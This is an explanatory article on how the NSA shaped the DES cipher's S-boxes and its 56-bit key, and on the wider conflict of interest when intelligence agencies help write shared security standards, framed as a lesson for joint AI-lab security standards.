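# How intelligence agencies weakened shared security standards, from the DES key to Dual_EC_DRBG, and what this means for joint AI lab security standards

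## Who writes shared security standards, and why do intelligence agencies take part?

A shared security standard is a published technical specification that many organisations or countries adopt to protect their data. Web browsing, email and card payments all depend on such standards. Signals intelligence agencies, which intercept and decipher communications for governments, have helped to write some of them since the 1970s, but they also want to read the data the standards protect. Two well-documented cases involve the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977 was a cipher with a shorter key than its designers at IBM had wanted, and Dual_EC_DRBG, from 2006, was a random-number generator to which the NSA very probably held a secret key. The same conflict of interest would arise if rival states wrote security standards for AI laboratories together, because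 each would have reason to want the other's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

### Keys and exhaustive search

When a customer tries to withdraw money from a bank machine, the machine asks the bank's central computer for approval over lines that the bank does not control. Someone who taps the line could read the account number, and someone who can alter traffic could turn a refusal into an approval. Lloyds Bank in London faced this problem in 1971, when it asked IBM how to secure a cash dispenser, and IBM sent a cipher called Lucifer, according to Thomas Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War* (1998), an internal history that the NSA later declassified.

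Encryption needs an algorithm, the procedure for scrambling a message, and a key, a string of secret bits that steers the procedure. In the simplest case, both sides hold the same key, as a bank machine and the bank's central computer do. An online shop and a new customer cannot share a key in advance, so they use public-key cryptography, in which anyone may know the key that encrypts a message but only the recipient knows the key that decrypts it. Public-key methods are slow, so most systems use them only to pass along an ordinary shared key (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022, *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*).

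Cryptographers have held since the 1880s that the algorithm should be public and only the key secret. Secret algorithms tend to leak, or someone reconstructs them from the product. *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective by the US standards agency NIST, cites mobile phones and video disc players whose makers kept their algorithms secret. The algorithms got out anyway, and the makers learned that the designs were insecure when the products were already on sale. Publishing an algorithm gives outsiders a chance to find flaws before products go on sale.

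When an encryption algorithm is public, an attacker can always try every key until one decrypts the intercepted message into readable text. This is called exhaustive search, or brute force. Each added bit doubles the number of keys. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would take about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, 585 years for 64 bits, and 10²² years for 128 bits. On average, it would find the key in half that time. A thousand such machines could try every 64-bit key in about seven months, so whether a key is long enough depends on the attacker's budget and on how long the data must stay secret. Cryptographers call a cipher strong if no attack on it is faster than exhaustive search.

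### Random numbers

All of this assumes that the attacker cannot guess how the key was generated. If the bank machine uses a 128-bit key but picks it from only a million candidates, the attacker only has to try those million. Key generation has failed badly before. During the Second World War, the Soviet cryptographic office reused keys that were safe to use only once, and the NSA broke the traffic a decade later.

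Computers can collect true randomness from physical processes, but too slowly for the number of keys they need. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the usual remedy. The computer collects a little physical randomness, removes any bias, and keeps the short result, the seed, secret. A random-number generator then stretches the seed into as many bits as the software needs. The generator is an ordinary algorithm, so the same seed always gives the same output. Between requests it keeps an internal state, a secret number from which it computes both the next output and the next state.

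A good generator must produce balanced output, unlike a die that rolls six too often. It must also keep its state hidden, so that nobody who sees some of its output can work out the rest. This matters because security protocols send some random numbers unencrypted. Suppose the bank machine starts each session by sending a new public number, so that nobody can replay yesterday's approval, and then uses the same generator to make the session's key. (Real bank networks differ from this simplified example.) An eavesdropper who can work out the state from the public number can compute the key just as the machine did. Because he doesn't have to search for the key, a longer one would not stop him. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a web page from the same researchers, adds that such an attacker can forge messages as well as read them.

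### From designer to user

The bank almost certainly did not choose the generator in its machines, and the programmers who wrote the machines' software may not have thought much about it either. A cryptographer designs and publishes an algorithm, and other researchers try to break it. A standards body selects it and specifies every detail of its inputs and outputs. Programmers build it into a cryptographic library, a ready-made package such as the open-source OpenSSL, Microsoft's SChannel or BSAFE, from the US company RSA Security. The manufacturer's developers use the library in the machine's software, and the bank buys the machine.

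Developers rely on standards because reading the research and judging algorithms for themselves would take a great deal of time. Bernstein and colleagues note that those who design their own random number generators usually produce something unsafe. Standards also let one company's bank machine talk to another company's central computer. Kostyuk and Landau even call an algorithm that is not a standard "a mathematical curiosity", unfit for products. Relying on standards is sensible, but it means that everyone who uses one inherits whatever the standards body approved, and hardly anybody checks it again.

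Three organisations matter most here, and outsiders have very different access to them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) until 1988, is part of the US Department of Commerce and is not a regulator. The Brooks Act of 1965 let it set standards for the computers that the federal government buys. It publishes these as Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) and also issues recommendations called Special Publications. (Dual_EC_DRBG appeared in a Special Publication, although Kostyuk and Landau call it a FIPS.) A FIPS formally applies only to federal agencies outside national security, but companies in the US and abroad adopt many of them, partly because industry trusts NIST not to favour any firm or country. NIST's documents are free to read, and university cryptographers play a large part in reviewing them.

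The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit body whose membership fees keep out most universities. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) admits only national standards bodies, and ANSI represents the United States. Both sell their standards at prices that Bernstein and colleagues say hinder public evaluation. The NIST cryptographer John Kelsey later described ANSI's public review as "not very public".

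These bodies also adopt each other's work. DES became a FIPS in 1977 and an ANSI standard in 1981. It then became part of a family of standards for the financial industry, which brought it to bank networks that no federal rule covered. Work also moves from ANSI to NIST. Most of the proposals at a 2004 NIST workshop on random numbers came from work already under way at ANSI. An algorithm can therefore collect approvals from bodies where few independent experts examine it before it reaches one where many do.

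### FIPS validation

The US government makes these documents a condition of sale through FIPS validation. A vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test its cryptographic module, the component that does the encrypting. If the module conforms, it receives a numbered certificate. NIST set up the programme in July 1995 with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. Federal agencies in both countries accept the certificates.

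Vendors that want government customers have little choice but to get their cryptography validated. NIST tells federal agencies to treat data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unencrypted, however good the algorithm is. A vendor can call a product "compliant" without a certificate, since the word means only that the vendor believes the product meets the requirements. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day on which agencies could put modules validated under the older rules, FIPS 140-2, into new systems, so vendors have to return for tests under FIPS 140-3.

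The laboratories check whether a module follows the standard, not whether the standard is sound or whether the finished product uses the module properly. If the standard itself is flawed, a module has to reproduce the flaw to pass.

### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects those of the United States. In a letter in NSA's *60 Years of Defending Our Nation* (2012), the Director of National Intelligence credited it with "intercepting our adversaries' communications and securing and protecting our own". The first job is far better known. Susan Landau, in *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2014), points out that David Kahn's classic history of codebreaking gives fifty pages to the NSA's interception work and ten to its protective work. She also writes that the protective side worked quietly from the late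 1990s on to make civilian networks safer, so it would be wrong to treat every contribution from the agency as sabotage.

Protecting communications and breaking into them require the same knowledge, since the best judge of a cipher is someone who breaks ciphers for a living. In the early 1970s, nearly all such people in the United States worked for the government. The most advanced techniques were secret, and the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes cryptography up to that decade as largely the province of the National Security Agency (NSA). When the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) asked companies for a national encryption algorithm in 1973, it had no cryptographer on its staff, according to Kostyuk and Landau. That year it hired Dennis Branstad from the NSA to run the project. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's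 staff report, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), states that the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, saw the NSA as the only place in government with competent cryptological expertise.

NBS had good reason to ask the NSA for help, but the NSA was divided over whether to take part. It did not want its design methods made public, which ruled out handing over one of its own ciphers. Its interception staff also disliked the idea, because a good commercial standard could spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, whose communications the agency wanted to intercept. But the Soviet Union had recently been found to be collecting information on a large scale from the telephone calls of the US government and its defence contractors. Johnson, in the NSA history, records that this revived the veteran cryptologist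 Frank Rowlett's old argument that securing one's own communications matters more in the long run than reading the enemy's. The protective side won, and the debate moved to limiting the damage to interception. A single influential standard also offered an advantage for interception, since it might drive competing ciphers off the market and leave the NSA fewer to worry about.

Congress later wrote the arrangement into law. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST responsible for civilian standards but told it to draw on the NSA for technical advice and assistance. In 1989 the two agencies agreed to set up a joint working group with three members from each. Disputes could go up to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense. Kostyuk and Landau think Defense was extremely likely to win them, and report that the NSA's members overrode NIST's on several standards in the 1990s. Congress's Office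 of Technology Assessment concluded that staff talks under the agreement could delay, change or end NIST projects without the oversight that the law required. The National Research Council notes that officials of both agencies disagreed. NIST's security division was also short of money for decades, which did not help it become less dependent on the NSA. In a later account of how it develops standards, NIST acknowledged a "possibility for tension" between promoting strong cryptography and other agencies' national security missions, and said that it makes its own decisions.

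### Four ways to influence a standard

An agency that helps write a standard can influence its strength, its constants, the rules for testing it, and who buys products that use it.

The most direct way for an agency to influence a standard is through its strength. The agency can argue for a longer or shorter key, or for changes to the algorithm that close or leave open a shortcut for attackers. Removing eight bits from the bank machine's key cuts the work of an exhaustive search by a factor of 256. An agency can also use its influence to make a standard stronger, and it may strengthen one part of a design while weakening another.

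Constants are fixed numbers that a standard specifies and every product copies. Most are harmless, but in some algorithms, whoever chooses the constants can do so in a way that lets them keep a related secret, much as a lock manufacturer might keep a master key. The numbers look arbitrary either way. Designers can address the suspicion by using verifiably generated constants, which are produced by a public procedure that any reader can repeat.

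Testing rules can remove a choice that a standard allows. Bernstein and colleagues found that the Dual_EC_DRBG standard let users replace the printed constants with their own, but laboratories could certify only products that used the printed ones. A vendor that needed a certificate therefore could not use its own constants.

A bad algorithm does harm only if products use it, and government purchases can determine whether they do. In 1995 the US Defense Department specified Fortezza, a security card containing an NSA-designed cipher, in an order for 750,000 units. Withholding approval can also affect which algorithms products use. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES. When it announced that it would stop endorsing them after 1988, the banking industry immediately worried about the cost of replacing its equipment. An agency can also pay a software company to make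 a particular algorithm the default.

### Open and hidden weakness

Anyone who reads a standard with a short key can count the bits, estimate how hard it would be to try every key, and decide not to rely on it. The US government proposed a standard with an even more obvious weakness in 1993. This was the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls whose keys government agencies would hold in two parts. Of the 320 comments that NIST received, 318 opposed it. NIST still adopted the standard in 1994, but its use was voluntary, and buyers could know that the government would hold the keys.

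Readers of a standard can count the bits in a short key, but a hidden weakness has no such visible measure. A hidden weakness is a back door if it is deliberate and only the holder of a secret can use it. That exclusive access lasts until someone steals the secret or finds another way in. An open weakness, by contrast, helps every attacker with enough computers, including rivals of the agency that wanted it.

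Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether an agency has weakened a standard. At the NSA's request, IBM withheld part of its reasoning for the design of DES, and critics could not tell whether the agency had made the published tables better or worse, even though they could read every number in them.

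## Did the NSA strengthen the DES cipher?

The tables of numbers in DES, which cryptographers call S-boxes, protect the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that university researchers did not publish until 1990. Don Coppersmith, who helped design the tables at IBM, confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had built the tables to withstand it. The NSA was also involved, but the people who took part disagree about whether it only advised IBM or changed the tables itself.

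### The cipher

DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits, which is eight characters of ordinary text. It first rearranges the bits of a block in a fixed order (this adds next to nothing to security) and splits them into a left and a right half of 32 bits each. The halves then go through 16 rounds. In each round, DES does the following:

1. It expands a copy of the right half from 32 bits to 48 by repeating half of the bits.
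2. It combines those 48 bits with 48 bits of the key, a different selection in each round. The operation is XOR, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.
3. It cuts the result into eight groups of six bits and looks up each group in its own S-box, a table that gives four bits for every possible six.
4. It rearranges the resulting 32 bits in another fixed order, called the permutation P, and XORs them with the left half.
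5. It swaps the two halves, so that the next round changes the other one.

XORing the same bits twice cancels out, so the recipient decrypts by running the rounds again with the key selections in reverse order. Coppersmith points out that this would work whatever steps 1 to 4 did. A designer could therefore fill the S-boxes with badly chosen numbers and the cipher would still encrypt and decrypt correctly, so someone who only used it would never notice.

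The S-boxes matter so much because they are the only non-linear part of DES. Everything else moves bits around or XORs them. If the S-boxes did only that, every bit of the encrypted message would be the XOR of certain message bits and key bits, and an attacker could find the key by solving simultaneous equations. DES's resistance to attacks faster than trying every key therefore depends heavily on the 512 numbers in the S-boxes, 64 in each of the eight tables.

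### Following a difference through the cipher

DES mixes in key bits before every table lookup, so an attacker who knows a message but not the key loses track of the message in the first round. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found a way around this, described in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993). The attacker follows two messages at once and looks only at the difference between them. He also has to get the machine that holds the key to encrypt messages he chooses.

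Suppose the six bits on their way to the first S-box are 000001 in one message and 110101 in the other. Their XOR, 110100, has a 1 wherever they differ. If the six key bits are 100011, DES XORs them with both sets of bits, and the S-box receives 100010 and 010110. The attacker doesn't know either value, but their XOR is still 110100. A key bit of 1 flips that bit in both messages and a key bit of 0 flips it in neither, so the key doesn't change which bits differ. In symbols, with k as the key, (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

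The S-box then turns the two inputs into two outputs, and the attacker wants to predict how those differ. The 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs whose difference is 110100. An even spread would give each of the 16 possible output differences two pairs. Coppersmith uses this case as his example because the spread is so uneven: only eight output differences can occur, and 0010 occurs for eight of the 32 pairs. The distribution, from the table that Biham and Shamir printed for the first S-box, is this:

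| Output difference | Input pairs that produce it (of 32) |
|---|---|
| 0010 | 8 |
| 0111 | 6 |
| 0001 | 4 |
| 1101 | 4 |
| 0011 | 3 |
| 1000 | 3 |
| 1111 | 3 |
| 0100 | 1 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 |

The unevenness reveals key bits. With the inputs and key above, the S-box produces an output difference of 1101. An attacker who learns this difference knows that the inputs formed one of only four pairs. Each pair is compatible with two keys, since either member could belong to either message, so only eight of the 64 possible values for the six key bits remain. A second pair of messages, 100001 and 010101, gives an output difference of 0011 and on its own leaves six candidates. Only two values are on both lists, 010111 and the true key 100011. The attacker could tell them apart with a third pair that has a different input difference.

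The attacker sees only the input to round 1 and the output of round 16, so he has to guess what happens in between. Biham and Shamir illustrate this with three rounds. They take two messages that differ in five particular bits, two in the right half and three in the left. In the first round, the right-half difference reaches only the first S-box, and for 14 of its 64 possible inputs the output difference cancels the three-bit difference in the left half. When this happens, both messages enter the second round with the same right half, so that round produces the same output for both. The third round repeats the first, so the whole pattern holds with probability (14/64)², or about 5%.

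To attack the full cipher, he picks a pattern that covers most of the rounds and has the machine encrypt many pairs of messages with the right starting difference. If a pair followed the pattern, he can work out the output differences in the last round. The encrypted messages contain the inputs to that round, so he can narrow down the key bits as above. Most pairs don't follow the pattern, and the keys he derives from them are more or less random. He counts how often each candidate comes up, and with enough pairs the correct one comes up most often. The number of pairs he needs depends on how likely the best pattern is.

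### How the S-boxes resist the attack

Coppersmith lists eight criteria for the S-boxes and three for the permutation P. One of the eight only fixes the size of the tables, since six bits in and four out was the most that would let all of DES fit on a single chip in 1974. The most important of the others for security are these:

- **S-2.** No single output bit should be close to a linear function of the input bits.
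- **S-3.** If the first and last input bits stay fixed and the middle four vary, each of the 16 possible outputs appears exactly once.
- **S-4 and S-5.** Changing one input bit, or both of the two middle ones, changes at least two output bits.
- **S-6.** Two inputs that differ in their first two bits and agree in their last two never give the same output.
- **S-7.** For any input difference, no output difference comes from more than eight of the 32 pairs.

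The 110100 example, with eight pairs out of 32, is at the limit of S-7. Under this rule, each S-box that receives two different inputs (Coppersmith calls such a box "active") produces the predicted output difference at most one time in four. Coppersmith treats the boxes as independent to simplify the analysis, and under that assumption a pattern with n active boxes holds with probability at most (1/4)ⁿ.

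Most of the remaining criteria ensure that every pattern activates many boxes. Under S-4 and S-5, a single active box changes at least two output bits, which the permutation P sends to different S-boxes. Coppersmith uses arguments of this kind to show that, with one exception, a pattern must activate at least 1.6 boxes per round on average. The chance that such a pattern survives all 16 rounds is therefore below one in 10¹⁵.

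The exception is a pattern in which two different inputs to a round give the same output. The difference then vanishes, and the attacker can predict the next round's difference with certainty. S-6 prevents this when only two neighbouring boxes receive different inputs. Neighbouring S-boxes share two message bits, because step 1 repeats them. If the left-hand box gives the same output for both messages, then by S-3 its two inputs must differ in their last bit, which is also the second bit of the right-hand box. By the same argument, if the right-hand box gives equal outputs, its inputs must differ in their first bit. The right-hand box's inputs then differ in their first two bits and agree in their last two, and under S-6 such inputs never give the same output. So the attacker needs at least three neighbouring boxes.

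IBM wrote its last criterion, S-8, for this case. The designers arranged the S-boxes to make the most likely three-box pattern as unlikely as they could. That pattern uses the first three S-boxes and has a probability of 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about one in 234. With S-7 alone, the probability could have been as high as one in 64.

That difference compounds over the cipher's rounds. Biham and Shamir used this pattern in an attack that skipped the first and last few rounds, so the pattern had to hold for only 12 rounds, six of which have active boxes. With a chance of one in 234 at each of those six rounds, the chance that it holds throughout is about one in 1.6 × 10¹⁴. If the chance at each had been one in 64, the overall chance would have been about one in 7 × 10¹⁰, and the attack would have needed about 2,400 times fewer messages.

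### What the attack cost, and what happened to altered versions

Biham and Shamir estimate that their attack needs 2^47.2 chosen messages, about 1.6 × 10^14. This is fewer than the 2^56 keys of an exhaustive search, and the attack was the first published one to beat exhaustive search on the full cipher. Coppersmith thinks the comparison is misleading, with good reason. An attacker can try keys on his own computers, but the victim's machine has to encrypt the chosen messages, which total more than 1.2 × 10^15 bytes. A bank machine that encrypted a million messages every second would need about five years. Biham and Shamir reply in part that the attack still works if the bank keeps changing its key, because the attacker can collect messages under many different keys and needs to find only one of those keys in time to forge a large transfer. Even so, nobody has explained how he would get a bank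 to encrypt that many messages for him.

Biham and Shamir found better evidence about the S-boxes by altering them. DES with random S-boxes was very easy to break, and changing a single entry in one table could make the cipher weaker. Just reordering the eight tables could reduce the number of chosen messages needed for an attack from 2⁴⁷ to about 2³⁸, roughly 500 times fewer, which is what one would expect if the designers had chosen the order to satisfy S-8. No replacement for the permutation P made the cipher stronger, and many made it much weaker. Anyone can repeat these tests with the published tables, so the results don't depend on trusting IBM or the NSA.

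### Linear cryptanalysis

DES was less resistant to linear cryptanalysis, an attack that the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. The attack exploits places where an S-box is nearly linear. To find them, the attacker compares the XOR of some input bits with the XOR of some output bits. In an ideal S-box, the two would agree for half of the 64 inputs. In the fifth S-box of DES, the second input bit agrees with the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 inputs. By linking such imbalances from round to round, the attacker can learn the XOR of certain key bits.

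Susan Landau writes in *Standing the Test of Time* (2000) that the attack needs about 2⁴³ messages, around 9 × 10¹², and that 12 workstations used it to break a DES message in 50 days in 1994. The attacker only has to know the messages, not choose them. Landau and Coppersmith both still consider the attack harder in practice than exhaustive search, because it is difficult to collect so many messages encrypted under the key.

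The S-box criteria explain the gap. S-2 limits how close any single output bit can be to a linear function of the input bits, but the imbalance in the fifth S-box involves all four output bits. Coppersmith writes that a stronger rule covering every combination of output bits would have helped, and that as far as he remembers, IBM had no such rule. Landau concludes that the designers had not anticipated Matsui's attack, linear cryptanalysis. That seems the most natural reading of IBM's role, but it leaves open whether anyone at the NSA knew of the technique at the time.

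### Who did the strengthening?

Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's DES group, makes the strongest claim for the company's independence. Wikipedia's *Data Encryption Standard* quotes him as saying that IBM developed the algorithm entirely with its own staff and that "The NSA did not dictate a single wire!" Coppersmith also credits his colleagues and describes the NSA's contribution as technical advice. IBM had its own name for differential cryptanalysis, the "T attack", which suggests that its staff worked with the technique themselves rather than just receiving a list of rules. But Coppersmith does not explain how the team first came to know it.

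Accounts from the NSA give the agency a larger role. According to Johnson's history, the NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance, worked with him on the design, and worked closely with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes. Dickie George, a senior NSA official who had been on one of the teams that evaluated DES, went further at a 2011 conference. He said "We had to change the S-boxes" because the originals could not withstand practical attacks, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). George had spent a year reconstructing the story from documents of the time, and admitted that the different teams' notes did not all agree.

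Among the IBM witnesses, Alan Konheim's account fits this version best. He helped develop DES and, as he recalls in *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*, managed Horst Feistel, the inventor of Lucifer, from 1971. Other writers quote him as saying that IBM sent the S-boxes to the NSA and they came back changed. The quotation is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than Coppersmith's signed paper.

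All of these people had reasons to tell the story their way. IBM was selling DES equipment and did not want customers to think the NSA had designed the cipher. George was speaking to an audience that had been suspicious of his agency for 35 years. He said the NSA had seen no need to change anything except the S-boxes, but Johnson records that it pressed IBM for a much shorter key. I trust Johnson most on this point, because he wrote for readers inside the agency and reports that pressure in the same paragraph as the help with the S-boxes.

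The accounts can be partly reconciled. The NSA could have tested IBM's early tables, found them inadequate and explained what better ones had to do, and IBM could then have generated the new tables itself. *The Data Encryption Standard* (1987), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives a similar account, in which IBM altered the S-boxes on the NSA's advice before submitting the algorithm to NBS. In *IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?* (2004), a thread on a cryptography mailing list, one contributor passed on a story that IBM's computers printed candidate tables that met a set of mathematical requirements, and the chip designers picked the set that took up the least space, with no NSA involvement in that final choice. This is hearsay, but it would make Tuchman's denial literally true even if the NSA had helped to write the requirements, though it would not explain Konheim's remark.

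Somebody probably added the protection against differential cryptanalysis sometime between Lucifer, IBM's earlier cipher, and DES, which is also when the NSA began to work with IBM. Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of Lucifer with only 24 pairs of encrypted messages, while eight rounds of DES took about 16,000 chosen messages. None of these accounts includes IBM's earlier S-boxes, which would let anyone measure how much the later changes improved the design.

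It is safe to conclude that the final S-boxes are strong against differential cryptanalysis, that their designers intended this, and that the NSA influenced them. The 1978 Senate inquiry's statement that the NSA "indirectly assisted" is consistent with nearly all the testimony. Whether the NSA taught IBM the attack, or IBM found it first and the NSA checked the result, remains unsettled. Resistance to one attack doesn't rule out other weaknesses in the S-boxes, but decades of public study have not found a trap door.

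### Why IBM kept its reasons secret

IBM could have answered many of its critics by publishing the criteria. Coppersmith explains that IBM decided against this after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack. A competent reader of S-7 would have asked why the designers cared so much about differences between pairs of inputs, and might have worked out the attack.

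Differential cryptanalysis works against many ciphers, and the NSA wanted to keep the advantage it gave the United States over other countries. FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, shows how useful the secret was. NTT's cryptographers designed it without knowing about the technique. They described the eight-round version as better than DES in several respects, but Biham and Shamir broke it with about 128 chosen messages.

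The secrecy also made the strength of DES look suspicious. By late 1976, Martin Hellman of Stanford and six colleagues had recovered several of the design criteria just by studying the tables. They could see that the numbers had a deliberate structure, but IBM would not explain its purpose, and a trap door would also have required some structure. David Kahn, the historian of codebreaking, supported the trap-door theory that year. According to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* (1996), IBM answered that 17 man-years of intensive cryptanalysis had gone into the design, but outsiders could not check this. Experts at a 1977 NBS workshop concluded that DES was sound, but complained that they could not fully assess it without the missing criteria.

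IBM's team kept differential cryptanalysis secret for 18 years, until Biham and Shamir had rediscovered and published it. Coppersmith then told them that his team had already known about it, and his 1994 paper set out the design criteria, which anyone can check against the published tables. Biham and Shamir also asked him whether it was the strongest attack on DES that the team had known. He refused to answer, saying only that he still believed DES was viable.

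## What did the 56-bit key cost DES users?

The 56-bit key gave DES users roughly 12 fewer years of protection than a 64-bit key would have. IBM had planned on 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. Losing eight bits made an exhaustive search 256 times cheaper. Martin Hellman, the Stanford cryptographer who led the criticism of DES, estimated in 1976 that the cost of computing fell by a factor of ten every five years. At that rate, a 256-fold drop takes about 12 years. In 1998 a non-profit group built a machine that could try every 56-bit key in nine days. At Hellman's rate, nobody could have built one that did the same for 64-bit keys at a similar price until about 2010.

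### How IBM and the NSA settled on 56 bits

According to Johnson's internal NSA history, once the agency had agreed to help with a public standard, it asked whether a cipher could withstand everything except a massive brute-force attack and still be weak enough for very sophisticated, expensive techniques to break. The NSA's requests to IBM fit that aim. Better S-boxes blocked shortcuts that a clever attacker with little money might use, while a shorter key kept exhaustive search affordable for a wealthy one. The agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

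IBM gave a more mundane reason. Landau reports the company's claim that its engineers had insisted on parity bits, which let a machine detect errors in a copied key. DES keys do take up 64 bits, eight of which only detect errors. But this doesn't explain why IBM took the parity bits out of the 64 secret ones when it could have added eight more. Johnson, who was writing for insiders, is the more reliable source here too. Both accounts may be true, though, since the eight spare bits would have been an obvious place to put parity once the two sides had agreed on 56.

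Writers also disagree about IBM's original key length, because they mean different designs. Schneier reports a complaint that the NSA had cut the key from 128 bits, the key length of the best-known version of Lucifer, the cipher that IBM reworked into DES. Landau and Johnson both give 64 bits for the reworked design. Some accounts say 112, which is the length of two DES keys together and may come from proposals to run DES more than once. None of these sources explains why IBM went from 128 bits to 64, so the evidence links only the final cut, from 64 bits to 56, to the NSA.

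### Estimating the price of a search

*Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) describes how a search for a DES key would work. The attacker needs one block of a message and its encrypted form, which he might get from bank messages that all begin with the same header. A test unit encrypts the block under one key after another until the result matches what he intercepted, and he confirms the key on a second pair. The units work independently, so a thousand of them finish in a thousandth of the time one would take.

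Whitfield Diffie, who worked with Hellman at Stanford, saw the opening when NBS published the proposed cipher in March 1975. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls that he first estimated $650 million for a machine that would break DES in a week. By the time he and Hellman had finished, they had the cost down to $20 million and the time down to a day. Their design used a million custom chips, each testing one key per microsecond, or 10¹² keys a second in all. At that speed, the lengths that IBM and the NSA discussed compare as follows:

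| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 213 days | 107 days |

NBS gave a very different estimate of 17,000 years, the time one of its test devices would need to try every key at 8 microseconds per encryption. (Eight microseconds times 2⁵⁶ is about 18,000 years.) NBS had built the device for practical tests, not for speed. A million of these devices would have finished in about a week. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether anyone could build a million fast units, and for how much.

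NBS held two workshops on DES in 1976. At the first, on 30 and 31 August, 20 specialists from industry, universities and government considered how to build a search machine. They agreed that chips could already be dense, fast, frugal with power or cheap, but thought it would take years of development to get all of that into one chip. The second workshop met on 21 and 22 September to examine the mathematics, and its members argued about the price again. (The Senate committee's report puts this meeting in September 1977, which is when NBS published the proceedings.) Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977), in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*, record much of the argument. The estimates from that period were far apart:

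| Who made the estimate | Cost | Time to try every key | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman | $20 million | About a day | Practical already, according to Hellman |
| Most participants in August, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | $10–12 million | 6 months to 10 years | After 2 to 10 years of construction |
| One scientist in August, according to the same committee | $72 million | Within a day | By 1990 |
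| Walter Tuchman, IBM | About $200 million | About a day | Not before 1981 |

Tuchman added that such a machine would probably not work and that nobody would ever build it. Hellman asked why NBS had not consulted the IBM group whose estimates were much lower, and Alan Konheim of IBM replied that those estimates left out development costs. That is a fair objection to any price based on chips alone, including Hellman's. But a large intelligence agency could have paid even Tuchman's price if it wanted the traffic badly enough.

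Some participants argued that frequent key changes would make a search pointless. Hellman answered that a machine that needs 12 hours per key could still recover a key within its first hour of use about once every 12 days, even if users changed keys hourly. Many users were much less careful. John Scantlin of Lexar, a company that planned to use DES for large money transfers, said his customers kept a key for as long as a month. They also typed keys from printable characters, which left only about 48 unpredictable bits, the key length the NSA had originally wanted. Konheim replied that IBM taught its customers to choose keys properly, and that any who then used their wives' names had themselves to blame.

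### What the experts accepted

The September workshop concluded that 48 bits would be too short for most uses, that 56 were adequate for business at the time, and that a longer key would be safer. Most of these experts would therefore have rejected the 48-bit key that the NSA had asked IBM to use. Several also opposed 56 bits, and most of those would have accepted 64.

The workshop kept the 56-bit key mainly because of the expected cost and delay of a longer one. An NBS official reported that Motorola expected a chip 10% more complex to take about two years longer to produce, and that Collins Radio could not make its high-speed chip with a larger key. Hellman saw no technical difficulty in a longer key. Howard Campaigne, who chaired the mathematics group, said nothing really limited the key's size, though his group judged 64 bits too expensive for most applications. It's hard to tell now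 who was right about the chips, but the manufacturers had designs in progress and good reason not to want them changed.

The participants also had a fairly clear idea of which attackers the key would stop. The same NBS official thought 56 bits were adequate against any attacker with less than $50 million to spend, but perhaps not against a richer one. Morris, of Bell Labs, thought DES was safe against people who only wanted money, but not against those with political or military aims. He didn't have access to the NSA's reasoning, but his description almost exactly matched the cipher that Johnson says the agency wanted.

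Hellman told the workshop he had information that the NSA had set the key size, and an NBS participant answered that his concerns were political. In April 1978, the Senate committee published its findings on the charge that the NSA had forced IBM to shorten the key. It found that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had not tampered with the design. According to the committee, IBM had made all the relevant decisions and agreed that the key was more than adequate for commercial use. The committee declined to judge the scientific dispute, but reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES adequate for at least five to ten years. It also noted that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve Board for transferring funds.

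The committee had interviewed staff at the NSA, NBS and IBM and had read over 200 pages of documents, and Johnson's later account doesn't contradict its finding on the key. But its public summary called the key "sufficient" without mentioning the facts that mattered most to a user. The NSA had asked for 48 bits and, according to Johnson, wanted a key short enough to attack by exhaustive search.

### The searches of the 1990s

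DES outlasted the five to ten years, and Landau considers it to have been strong until the mid-1990s. But published designs for search machines became cheaper and more detailed. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research, a telephone company's laboratory, described a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. His design, published in *Efficient DES Key Search*, used only mature technology to avoid guesses about future chips. The machine would have been about 70 times cheaper and about three times faster than the $72 million machine a scientist had predicted for 1990. According to Diffie, Wiener remarked that one of his company's directors could have hidden the cost in a departmental budget.

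The first public searches for DES keys ran on volunteers' computers. In 1997 the company RSA offered a prize for breaking a message encrypted with DES, and volunteers across the internet found the key in five months, after trying a quarter of the possible keys. A second contest in 1998 took 39 days, even though the winning group had to try 85% of the keys. That group tested keys about 13 times as fast as the first.

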